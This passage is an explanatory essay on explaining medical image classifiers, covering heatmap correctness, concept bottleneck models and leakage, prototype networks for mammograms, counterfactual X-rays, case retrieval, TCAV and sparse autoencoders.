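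This is a problem for image-editing tests that could reveal whether a model relies on chest drains. Painting out either the drain or the background would change the score, so neither edit shows whether the feature is a misleading sign of disease or a correction for noise. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking the data, because drains are much more common in patients with a pneumothorax, while the background in this example is equally bright in patients with and without one.

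The reply by Haufe and colleagues is convincing for a heatmap that a doctor will read as a list of signs of disease, but it is weaker for a developer. If the classifier moved to a hospital where the background varied just as much but no longer reflected the exposure, its accuracy would again be 80.9%. The background has no association with pneumothorax at either hospital, so a method with the statistical association property would never mark the feature that caused the failure.

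Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, and they expect different needs to require different definitions of correctness. They describe their property as necessary but not sufficient. A chest drain would satisfy it, for example, because it is strongly associated with pneumothorax. The more general demand, that the inventor of a method should state which question it answers, doesn't depend on the property being right for every user.

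### Features that matter only in combination

The property is also problematic when features are informative only together. Suppose a classifier looks for dextrocardia, a condition in which the heart points to the right side of the chest, and a software fault has mirrored half of the X-rays at random, including the letter "L" that marks the patient's left. Neither the heart's side in the picture nor the letter's position is informative by itself, but together they determine the diagnosis, because the heart and the letter are on opposite sides only in patients with dextrocardia. A method with the property, applied to one feature at a time, could not mark either as important.

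Location causes a similar difficulty. A pneumothorax can be on either side and vary in size, so the brightness of a given pixel may have little association with the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that in image classification the informative features can differ between images, and that the information may lie entirely in relationships between features. For medical images, the definition would work better with structures, such as a lung edge, than with pixels at fixed positions.

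*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to cases like these. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output across similar training images. In one test, the label depended on a combination of two features, and a third was a suppressor. LIME and plain gradients gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal's answer is sensible, but it violates the original definition because neither of the other two features was associated with the label on its own.

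### Measuring correctness on brain scans

To measure correctness directly, researchers need images for which they know the right explanation. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, made such images from brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, resembling the white spots that appear in ageing brains. The lesions in each slice were either all round or all irregular, and a network had to classify the slice by their shape. Because the researchers had placed the lesions, they knew exactly where the relevant pixels were without needing a radiologist's outline.

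They scored each heatmap by its precision. If the lesions covered 500 pixels, they took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and calculated the share that fell inside a lesion. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several other methods on 2,371 slices that all the networks had classified correctly. The methods differed widely in precision, and even with classifiers more than 90% accurate, individual heatmaps ranged from very good to very poor. A doctor looking at a single heatmap would therefore have had little idea how far to trust it.

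The networks' earlier training also mattered. Some had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and others to tell male from female brain scans. The photograph-trained networks were more accurate on the lesions, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans produced better heatmaps. A developer who chose the most accurate network could therefore end up with worse explanations.

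A low score in this benchmark doesn't prove that a heatmap misrepresents the network. If a slice had five equal lesions and the network needed only one of them, a faithful map might score little more than 0.2, because four-fifths of its top pixels would have to come from outside that lesion. Oliveira and colleagues also note that pixels outside the lesions could act as suppressors by helping the network subtract normal brain tissue. A map that correctly showed this would score lower. So the score, like overlap with a radiologist's outline, can't show what the network used.

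Gjølbye and colleagues used smaller versions of these scans and reported that PatternLocal did better than existing methods. To deal with the first problem, they added a measure that penalises importance outside the lesions but not the omission of a lesion. However, they tuned every method on images with known answers. A hospital has no such answers for real scans, so it may not get the same results. PatternLocal also needs similar training images and works best when the images line up, as standard medical views often do.

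Artificial lesions are easier to control than real disease, but doctors don't diagnose patients by telling round spots from irregular ones. Doing badly on them is a good reason to doubt a method, because the conditions are unusually favourable, but a method that does well could still fail on a real scan.

### A scorecard for medical devices

At the FDA, Lago and colleagues take a more practical approach. Their framework, which Lago and colleagues first released as a preprint in 2025, consists of a scorecard that could accompany a medical device. One part describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures. The other reports results on four criteria, in this order:

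1. Consistency means that small changes to the image, such as noise or a slight rotation, produce only small changes in the explanation.
2. Plausibility means that the explanation agrees with what an expert would point to.
3. Fidelity is their word for faithfulness to the model.
4. Usefulness means that the explanation helps a clinician do the task better or faster.

They illustrated the first three with 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They trained the classifier on lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres and tested it on 5-millimetre lesions to make the task harder. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in a layer's feature maps, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect. When they varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the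 classifier's accuracy stayed stable. However, one of their examples is a 50-degree rotation, which is not a small change. Ablation CAM did better on plausibility and fidelity.

The fidelity results are hard to interpret. In one example, the researchers removed the region the heatmap had ranked highest. The prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, and they took this as a sign of high fidelity. But an unchanged prediction suggests that the classifier didn't need the region. Deletion tests also can't be used to distinguish a suppressor from a sign of disease, as the background example shows.

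Lago and colleagues set no passing thresholds, because they expect the right ones to vary between tasks. They didn't test usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals. The article carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent FDA policy, so a manufacturer can't treat a completed scorecard as a route to approval.

The framework's main weakness is that it checks plausibility before fidelity. Lago and colleagues want to save clinicians' time by filtering out poor explanations early. But they also describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this text would be faithful but implausible, so their procedure could discard it before anyone tested its fidelity. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

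## Can a classifier be built so that clinicians can follow its reasoning?

If a classifier needed no separate explanation, nobody would have to test whether a heatmap was faithful to it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes that they explain afterwards.

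### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a black box computed, it would itself be a model that people could understand, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the black box must therefore misdescribe it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

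An explanation may reproduce a classifier's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate a program that doesn't. Heatmaps also don't show how the classifier uses the region they highlight. Rudin shows two almost identical heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute".

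Her claim that explanations must be wrong holds for those that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "painting out the drain lowers this score from 0.9 to 0.2", can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. But a heatmap alone doesn't give a doctor a tested statement like this.

Many developers accept these problems because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her evidence is strongest for data with meaningful named features. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed faults in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly. For images, she claims only that developers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing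 accuracy, and she concedes that this takes more expertise and computation. To make companies do this work, she suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model divides the classifier into a network g, which scores a list of named findings in the image x, and a final step f, which works out the diagnosis from those scores:

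diagnosis = f(g(x))

The findings are the concepts, and they form a bottleneck because the pixels can affect the diagnosis only through them.

Suppose a woman has an X-ray of a painful knee. In osteoarthritis the cartilage wears away, so the gap between the bones narrows, and bony spurs grow at the edges of the joint. An imaginary model scores each finding from 0 to 3 and calculates the severity on the same scale:

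severity = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

The classifier gives the patient 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs. The severity is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, or moderate arthritis. Her doctor agrees about the narrowing but sees that the "spur" is the shadow of a clip on her bandage. He changes the score for spurs to 0, and the severity falls to 0.6, which rounds to 1, or mild arthritis. With an ordinary classifier, he could only have accepted or rejected the grade as a whole.

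In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained and tested models of this kind on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the severity of arthritis and scored ten findings, including narrowing, spurs and calcification. The table gives the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3. This measures the typical mistake but counts large mistakes more heavily.

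| Model | How it learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | f learns from the radiologists' findings, separately from g | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | g learns first, then f learns from the findings g predicts | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | g and f learn together | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | Learns the grade directly, without findings | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the X-rays. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted findings with the radiologists' values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

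These corrections came from the dataset, not from a doctor working with the model, and most of the values were one radiologist's opinion. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on grading knee arthritis, reports that radiologists often disagree about the grade, especially in early disease, so a doctor's corrections might help less. Knee arthritis is also a favourable case for the design, because radiologists use the findings directly to assign the grade. When Koh and colleagues tested models on photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck models, which relied on 112 attributes such as wing colour, misidentified 20% to 24% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

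### Information hidden in the findings

Suppose a concept bottleneck model replaces the pneumothorax classifier on the ward. Its score for "visible lung edge" is 0.95 when the X-ray shows an edge and a chest drain, 0.85 for an edge alone, 0.15 for a drain alone and 0.05 for neither. All four scores are right if they are read as yes or no. But a drain adds 0.10 with or without an edge, so the score also reveals whether a drain is present, and a flexible final step can learn to use that information. A patient whose lung had re-expanded around a drain might then get a high score for pneumothorax, even though the screen correctly showed no visible lung edge.

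Researchers use the term concept leakage when a model encodes extra information in its concept scores. A model can learn to do this whenever doing so lowers the loss. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that score similarly on their tasks but leak different amounts.

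Leakage can also spoil corrections, because a doctor who replaces a finding's value with 0 or 1 erases the extra information hidden in it along with the mistake. Koh and colleagues trained their joint models to minimise the error in the grade plus λ times the errors in the findings. When they set λ to only 0.01, the model's findings matched the radiologists' less well, and replacing the model's findings with the correct values made the grades slightly worse.

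*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the diagnosis with an inequality:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true finding, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the diagnosis. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with both answers equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the finding gives no information about the diagnosis, to 1 bit, when the finding fully determines it. A model leaks if its score gives more information about the diagnosis than the true finding would.

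*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average excess of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each finding by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Another design had an excess of only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't rely on hidden information in the findings. Low leakage is therefore reassuring only if the diagnosis depends on the findings. Each figure comes from a single training run.

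*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined concept embedding models trained on bird photographs. A simple classifier identified the species more accurately from the models' internal lists than from the concept scores they display, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in another. A user who read only the displayed scores would have missed the extra information in the lists.

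One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each finding. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of probabilities, and rounding them would remove the code for the drain in the example above. It would also discard uncertainty about a faint lung edge. If the list of findings is incomplete, the model's accuracy may depend on the hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that restricting the final step to the bottleneck can then reduce performance substantially.

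Some recent medical designs limit the ways image information can bypass a classifier's findings. *TRACE* (2026) compares MRI scans from two dates to assess whether glioblastoma, a brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Image features can affect its assessment only through its findings, and it calculates some findings from others by fixed rules, so correcting one updates any calculated from it. The paper acknowledges that the lists of numbers representing the findings may still carry extra information. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant from six findings that radiologists have rated, and gives each finding its own 64 of the network's 384 channels. The paper offers a guarantee about what the model can depend on, but notes that it does not cover plausibility.

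### Comparing a tumour with learned examples

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Barnett, Schwartz, Rudin and colleagues (2021) applied this design to breast masses on mammograms in *IAIA-BL*. Their model first classifies the margin of a mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with radiating spikes), then uses the result to estimate the chance of cancer.

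A convolutional network converts the area around the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, with 512 numbers at each. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers. The program subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up to get a distance d, which it converts to a similarity:

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a distance of 10 gives 0.1. For each prototype, the program averages the nine highest similarities among the 196 positions. Of the finished model's 11 prototypes, four are for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct margins and four for spiculated margins. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a real mammogram with the same type of margin, so that the program has an image of each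 prototype to show the radiologist.

A weighted sum of the 11 similarities gives a score for each type of margin, and another combines the three scores:

m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

chance of cancer = sigmoid((m − 155)/100)

For example, invented scores of −10, −10 and 20 give m = 160 + 100 + 120 = 380 and a 90% chance of cancer. Scores of 20, −10 and −10 give m = −280 and a 1% chance.

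The model is therefore also a concept bottleneck, with the types of margin as its findings. Barnett and colleagues trained the cancer-prediction step last and kept the rest of the network fixed, so training on the cancer labels could not encode hidden information in the margin scores.

### How radiologists' annotations enter the training

The team began with an existing prototype network, ProtoPNet, which had worked well on photographs of birds. It classified the margins accurately but relied on irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. For each of these, the program builds a mask with 0 at the marked pixels and 1 elsewhere, and multiplies this by the similarity map of every prototype for the correct type of margin. Any similarity that remains adds to the loss. If a prototype matched healthy tissue at two pixels, with similarities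 of 3 and 4, the penalty would be √(3² + 4²) = 5, while a match on the marked margin would add nothing. The program penalises prototypes for the wrong types wherever they match. On images without detailed marks, it penalises matches outside the lesion.

| | Barnett and colleagues' model | Original ProtoPNet | Ordinary network with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
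| AUC for cancer | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Share of highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Share of highlighted area on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer for the same masses reached an AUC of 0.91. They had more information than the model but worked on consumer monitors.

The test set had only 78 images, 75 of which were used to test cancer prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the model's AUC of 0.84 runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the study can neither establish nor rule out a real disadvantage of 0.03. The team also excluded 620 of their 1,136 images because the mass's margin was obscured or of a rare type, so a hospital would need another way to assess such masses. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so, as Barnett and colleagues point out, estimates of 5% and 95% would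 lead to the same decision. They left studies of radiologists using the model to future work.

### Similar in what respect?

The model matches a new mass to a spiculated one when the distance between their patches is small, which means only that two lists of 512 numbers are nearly the same. A radiologist will naturally assume that the spikes matched, but the patches might be close because the surrounding tissue is equally dense or because the two images have similar contrast, and nothing on the screen would show this. The original ProtoPNet illustrates the danger, as it reached an AUC of 0.911 with about half of its highlighted area outside the lesion.

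The annotations reduce the problem but do not solve it. In the improved model, 59% of the highlighted area still fell outside the marked parts of the margin. Some of this is unavoidable when a program stretches a 14 by 14 grid over an image. The penalty also controls only where a match occurs, so a prototype could match the right stretch of margin because of its brightness rather than its spikes. To test for this, researchers could smooth away the spikes while keeping the brightness the same and see whether the similarity fell. They could also ask radiologists to rank pairs of patches by similarity, then compare the rankings with the model's.

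### Which parts are transparent?

Lipton's three forms of transparency give different answers for different parts of these models.

| | From image to findings, both designs | From findings to grade, Koh and colleagues' knee model | From similarities to cancer, Barnett and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No | Possibly, as f is a small network | Yes, about 36 multiplications |
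| Decomposability | No | Only the inputs and output have plain meanings | Yes, if the similarities mean what they seem to |
| Algorithmic transparency | No | No | Partly, as the cancer step is a logistic regression |

In the mammography model, a person couldn't practically do even the comparison with the prototypes by hand, because it takes 196 × 11 × 512, or about 1.1 million, subtractions. At one per second, that is nearly 13 days of work. The weights in the last step are readable, but the −10 for indistinct margins describes only how the model's output changes when that score rises and the other two stay the same. It is not a measure of the cancer risk for women with indistinct masses.

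The knee model's final step is a neural network with three layers, so it is harder to follow than the weighted sum in the invented case. Koh and colleagues also tried a weighted sum. It was about as accurate without corrections, but correcting the findings helped less, and they couldn't explain why. The more transparent version was therefore less useful to a doctor who wanted to correct its findings.

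In both designs, the network that detects the findings is still a black box. A doctor can follow the step from "large bone spurs" to "moderate arthritis" but not the one from the pixels to "large bone spurs". *Certified, Not Explained* cites research showing that concept bottleneck models often ignore where a concept appears in the image, so a score for spurs may depend on pixels far from any spur.

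Even so, the doctor with the bandage clip could see that there was no spur without knowing how the network had arrived at a score of 3 for spurs. The design breaks a diagnosis into claims that a clinician can check against the image, though it doesn't make the network itself readable. This helps most when clinicians can judge the findings reliably, and least when the model's advantage is detecting findings they can't see.

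### Grote's defence of a moderate form

Grote accepts that most of the network stays opaque but still defends the approach. He distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which uses simple models such as decision trees, from a moderate form that combines a deep network with more readable components. He doubts that simple models can replace deep networks that perform very well on a clinical task. He thinks the moderate form is the most promising response to opacity in medicine, and his main example is the mammography model. A model built around medical knowledge is more likely to rely on signs of disease that hold at other hospitals, and a clinician who can see those signs has a better basis for overruling the model.

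His defence is conditional on evidence that such models give developers better control and reduce diagnostic errors, especially compared with existing explanation methods. He also questions whether the approach would work where medical knowledge is less advanced, for example in predicting how a disease will progress, because doctors might not know which findings to put in the bottleneck.

Grote also finds the boundary between built-in and post-hoc explanations blurry, and asks whether it matters if a map is part of the last layers or placed on top of them. It matters for the mammography model, because the final step uses only the similarity scores and could not produce a diagnosis without them. Deleting a Grad-CAM heatmap, by contrast, would leave the classifier's score unchanged. The similarity scores are therefore guaranteed to affect the result, but they may not mean what a radiologist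 takes them to mean.

### Is there a price in accuracy?

The largest body of evidence that interpretable models perform worse than black boxes comes from *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, in which Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies that had tested both on the same patients. The interpretable models had a lower AUC on average, by 0.063 in radiology, 0.058 in pathology and 0.071 in ophthalmology. Singh and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a fundamental limit.

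This average covers only existing models, so it can't establish a limit on future ones. The review included only studies that used SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, so it could have missed prototype networks and concept bottlenecks that didn't need these methods. It also excluded three studies of hybrid designs from the comparison, although the moderate form that Grote defends is a hybrid. The paper gives the fidelity of LIME as 0.81 in one place and 30–40% in another. Its figures are a reason to expect many existing interpretable models to perform worse, but they provide little evidence about the two designs described here.

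*Certified, Not Explained* states that concept bottleneck models lose some accuracy, whereas Barbiero and colleagues say that interpretable models now perform comparably to black boxes. The individual experiments suggest that both can be right, depending on the task. Radiologists define the grade of knee arthritis by the findings in the bottleneck, and adding the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The mammography model also matched the ordinary network at identifying the type of margin. It may have been less accurate at predicting cancer, which pathologists diagnose from tissue and for which the margin is only one of the clues on a mammogram.

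Some of a black box's advantage in accuracy may also come from cues it should not use. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network could have inferred a woman's age from the density of her breast tissue. Koh and colleagues trained models on images in which each bird species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%, although the ordinary network had been more accurate on unaltered photographs. The researchers designed this test to penalize reliance on the background, and they caution that the bottleneck models' benefit depends on the concepts used and on what changes between training and testing. Still, the result shows that a test set with the same misleading cues as the training data can exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable.

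Grote considers the trade-off an empirical question that better black boxes could reopen at any time. If he had to choose, he would prefer a stable and reasonably well understood model to one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. Developers can often avoid the choice for a while by adding to the findings a model uses. The mammography model judges a mass by its margin alone, and Barnett and colleagues say that including its shape would require little change. Until someone tries that, the gap of 0.03 is as likely to result from the short list of findings as from making the model interpretable.

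## What do altered images, similar cases, concepts and written reasons explain?

A heatmap shows a location at best. Other post-hoc explanations show what would change the classifier's answer, which earlier cases resemble the new one, which medical concepts affect the output, or what a doctor might write to support the diagnosis. These answer different questions, and a radiologist can easily mistake one for another.

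### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of the input altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. If an X-ray scores 0.9 for pneumothorax, the counterfactual might show the same chest with the lung re-expanded and score 0.1. This contrast fits Miller's finding that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A counterfactual can also show how a region would have to look for the answer to change, which a heatmap can't.

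The program that makes the altered image is designed to change the classifier's answer while keeping the image close to the original and making it look like a real X-ray. Realism matters because tiny pixel changes that no radiologist would notice can also change a network's answer.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) pursued all three using X-rays of normal lungs and of lungs with opacities (cloudy areas), which they treated as pneumonia. One generator network turns normal X-rays into pneumonia ones, and another does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish generated X-rays from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic images. The loss also penalises any difference between an X-ray and the result of converting it to the other class and back, which discourages needless changes.

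So far, nothing depends on the classifier. Mertes and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on its scores for the altered image. For a conversion from normal to pneumonia, it is:

penalty = p(normal)² + (1 − p(pneumonia))²

If the altered X-ray scores 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for normal, the classification has already changed, but the penalty is still 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The generator can lower the penalty by making the lungs cloudier. Mertes and colleagues wanted obvious changes that lay people would understand, and they admit that experts might find them exaggerated. They suggest aiming for a score just past the threshold instead, but did not test this thoroughly.

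The altered images changed the classifier's answer for 94.68% of the test X-rays. Without the added penalty, the same design changed it for 37.75%. Learning how two groups of X-rays differ was therefore not enough to show what this classifier responded to.

### What the generator adds

A generator learns from images in which several signs occur together, so it may change all of them when the classifier needed only one. Suppose it starts with the X-ray of a collapsed lung and a chest drain, re-expands the lung, removes the drain and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. A researcher then makes each change separately:

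| Lung | Drain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Present | 0.9 |
| Re-expanded | Removed | 0.1 |
| Re-expanded | Present | 0.9 |
| Collapsed | Removed | 0.1 |

Only the drain affected the classifier's answer. The generator's image was realistic and changed that answer, but a radiologist comparing it with the original would probably notice the lung first and conclude that the classifier had used the lung. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), another paper on altered chest X-rays, relied on radiologists to judge whether the changes were clinically relevant. Their judgment could not have exposed this mistake, because a re-expanded lung is clinically relevant.

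In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. They applied GANterfactual to brain scans and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between each altered scan and its original. Every distance was greater than the distances between 99% of pairs of different scans in the dataset. The altered scans also resembled one another, which suggests that the generator had learned a single template. Kelly and colleagues used the default training settings, so a better-tuned version might have distorted the scans less.

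One method alters images without using a generator. For a scan that the classifier labels as healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled as having a tumour and identifies a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough to produce the tumour label. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values until the classifier's answer changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. One version succeeded for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs, within fairly strict limits on how much the altered image could differ from the original.

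The altered patch need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues defend this because they want to audit the classifier, and an auditor should know if a medically meaningless change can produce a diagnosis of cancer. But an altered image shows only one change that is enough to reverse the classifier's answer. There may be many others, and none of them has to be the reason for the original answer. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

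### Did people understand the classifier better?

Mertes and colleagues also tested their images on people recruited online. They analysed the answers of 118 participants, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and predicted the classifier's answer for each.

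Participants shown counterfactual images predicted the answers much more accurately than the LIME and relevance propagation groups, and were more satisfied with their explanations. They also trusted the system more than the relevance propagation group did, but the difference in trust from the LIME group was not statistically significant.

The prediction task favoured counterfactual images, because they always change the X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis. If the lungs became clearer as a participant moved the slider from the original to the altered image, the classifier must have diagnosed pneumonia. Participants learned the correct answer after each X-ray, so they could pick up this rule without learning much about what the classifier based its diagnoses on.

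Participants also described the classifier's reasoning in their own words, and those who saw counterfactual images scored higher. But the researchers awarded points for mentioning opacity because opacity defined the pneumonia class in the dataset. The counterfactual images are some evidence that the classifier did use opacity, since they mainly changed opacity and usually reversed the classifier's answer. Still, several participants with heatmaps wrote that the classifier responded to areas outside the lungs, such as the abdomen. They got no points for this, although the heatmaps could have been correctly showing that the classifier relied on those areas.

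The results apply to lay people. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) include the study in their review of how clinicians evaluate explanations, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, although they acknowledge that the participants were non-experts. The study's 118 participants appear to make up about 14% of the 861 "clinicians" in the review. The review also reports the gain in trust without mentioning the exception for LIME.

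### Similar cases

To find similar cases, a program compares images by their embeddings, the lists of values they produce in one of the network's layers. It often uses the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which respond to a lung edge, a chest drain and the X-ray exposure. A new X-ray has the embedding (1, 3, 1). An archived X-ray of a re-expanded lung with a drain has (0, 3, 1), and one of a collapsed lung without a drain has (3, 0, 1). Their similarities to the new X-ray are 0.95 and 0.38, so the program returns the X-ray with the drain.

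This shows which earlier images the network represents most like the new one but, as with prototypes, not why their representations are similar. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers and, unlike those in the example, they have no names.

The similarity may also be irrelevant to the prediction. If the classifier's final weights were 0, 2 and 0, only the drain would affect the score, but all three numbers would affect which cases the program retrieved. The program might retrieve an archived X-ray partly because its exposure was similar. Unlike the similarities in a prototype network, these matches do not affect the score.

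Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried to make the matches easier to understand. They described each CT or MRI image by its few most active features, chosen from a large set that people can try to name. Images retrieved using five features had an average similarity of 0.954 to the original, compared with 0.976 for images retrieved using the full embedding. But they measured similarity with the full embedding, so the result shows that the short description agrees with the network and doesn't show whether a radiologist would find the cases alike. The study excluded scans showing disease, so it can't show whether the method would match one pneumothorax with another.

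### Testing a chosen concept

A developer who suspects that a classifier uses chest drains can test for this directly. Kim and colleagues introduced a method for doing so, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

The developer collects some X-rays with drains and some without, runs them through the network and records the values in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction in which the values change most directly from "no drain" to "drain" is the concept activation vector, v. For each X-ray, the program calculates how fast the pneumothorax output would rise if the layer's values moved in that direction:

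sensitivity = g · v

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's values. If g is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a move towards "drain" would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of pneumothorax X-rays with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the effect was positive for 90% of these X-rays, but it doesn't measure how large the effect was.

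Kim and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), the concepts included bleeding, new blood vessels and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues report that the scores were informative where the network departed from an expert's knowledge. Like the chest drain, the laser scars come from treatment, in this case for advanced disease. A network could give the right grade by detecting the treatment, and a doctor who knew this would be wary of using it on untreated patients.

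Any two groups of images will produce some vector, even if they differ only by chance. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) therefore describes repeating the process with 20 different sets of images without the concept and testing whether the scores were consistent. This test doesn't help if the images with the concept also share another feature. If most of the X-rays chosen to illustrate "visible lung edge" also contain drains, the vector will point partly towards drains. The classifier could then get a high score for lung edges while relying on drains, and the result would be plausible and statistically significant. Developers could avoid this by matching the two groups for drains, but *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that labelled images of concepts are hard to obtain in medicine.

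Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on images for which they roughly knew what the network used, and the scores closely followed the known answer. This is good evidence that TCAV can be faithful when the concept images are clean. But TCAV describes a whole class of images, so it can't show why the network gave one patient a score of 0.9, and it covers only concepts that somebody thought to test.

### Sparse autoencoders

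Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a list. A single value inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. Khosravi, in *Beyond Explainability*, gives the example of one that responds to both pneumothorax and fluid around the lung. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's values x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

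z = ReLU(Wₑx), x̂ = W_d z

loss = |x̂ − x|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the features few and small. People, or more often language models, then name each feature by examining the images that activate it most strongly.

The loss doesn't measure whether features match medical concepts, and this can affect which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a layer has two values, with lung edges in the direction (1, 0) and drains in the direction (0, 1). An X-ray with both has the values (3, 3). The autoencoder could represent it with 3 units of "edge" and 3 of "drain", for a sparsity penalty of 6λ. Or it could learn one feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and use 4.24 units of it, for a penalty of only 4.24λ. Both reconstruct the values perfectly. If edges and drains usually occur together, the autoencoder may learn one feature for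 the pair, and a radiologist who saw its top images might name it "collapsed lung".

Researchers can also get coarser or finer features by changing the settings of the method used to find them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network need not have one correct set of parts, just as biologists study both organs and cells. It recommends judging a set of features by how well it supports prediction and intervention. It also distinguishes a network's internal activity from what that activity represents, although researchers often use the word "feature" for both. Finding a direction in the activity that responds to some X-rays doesn't show whether it represents a drain, a collapsed lung or a patient under treatment.

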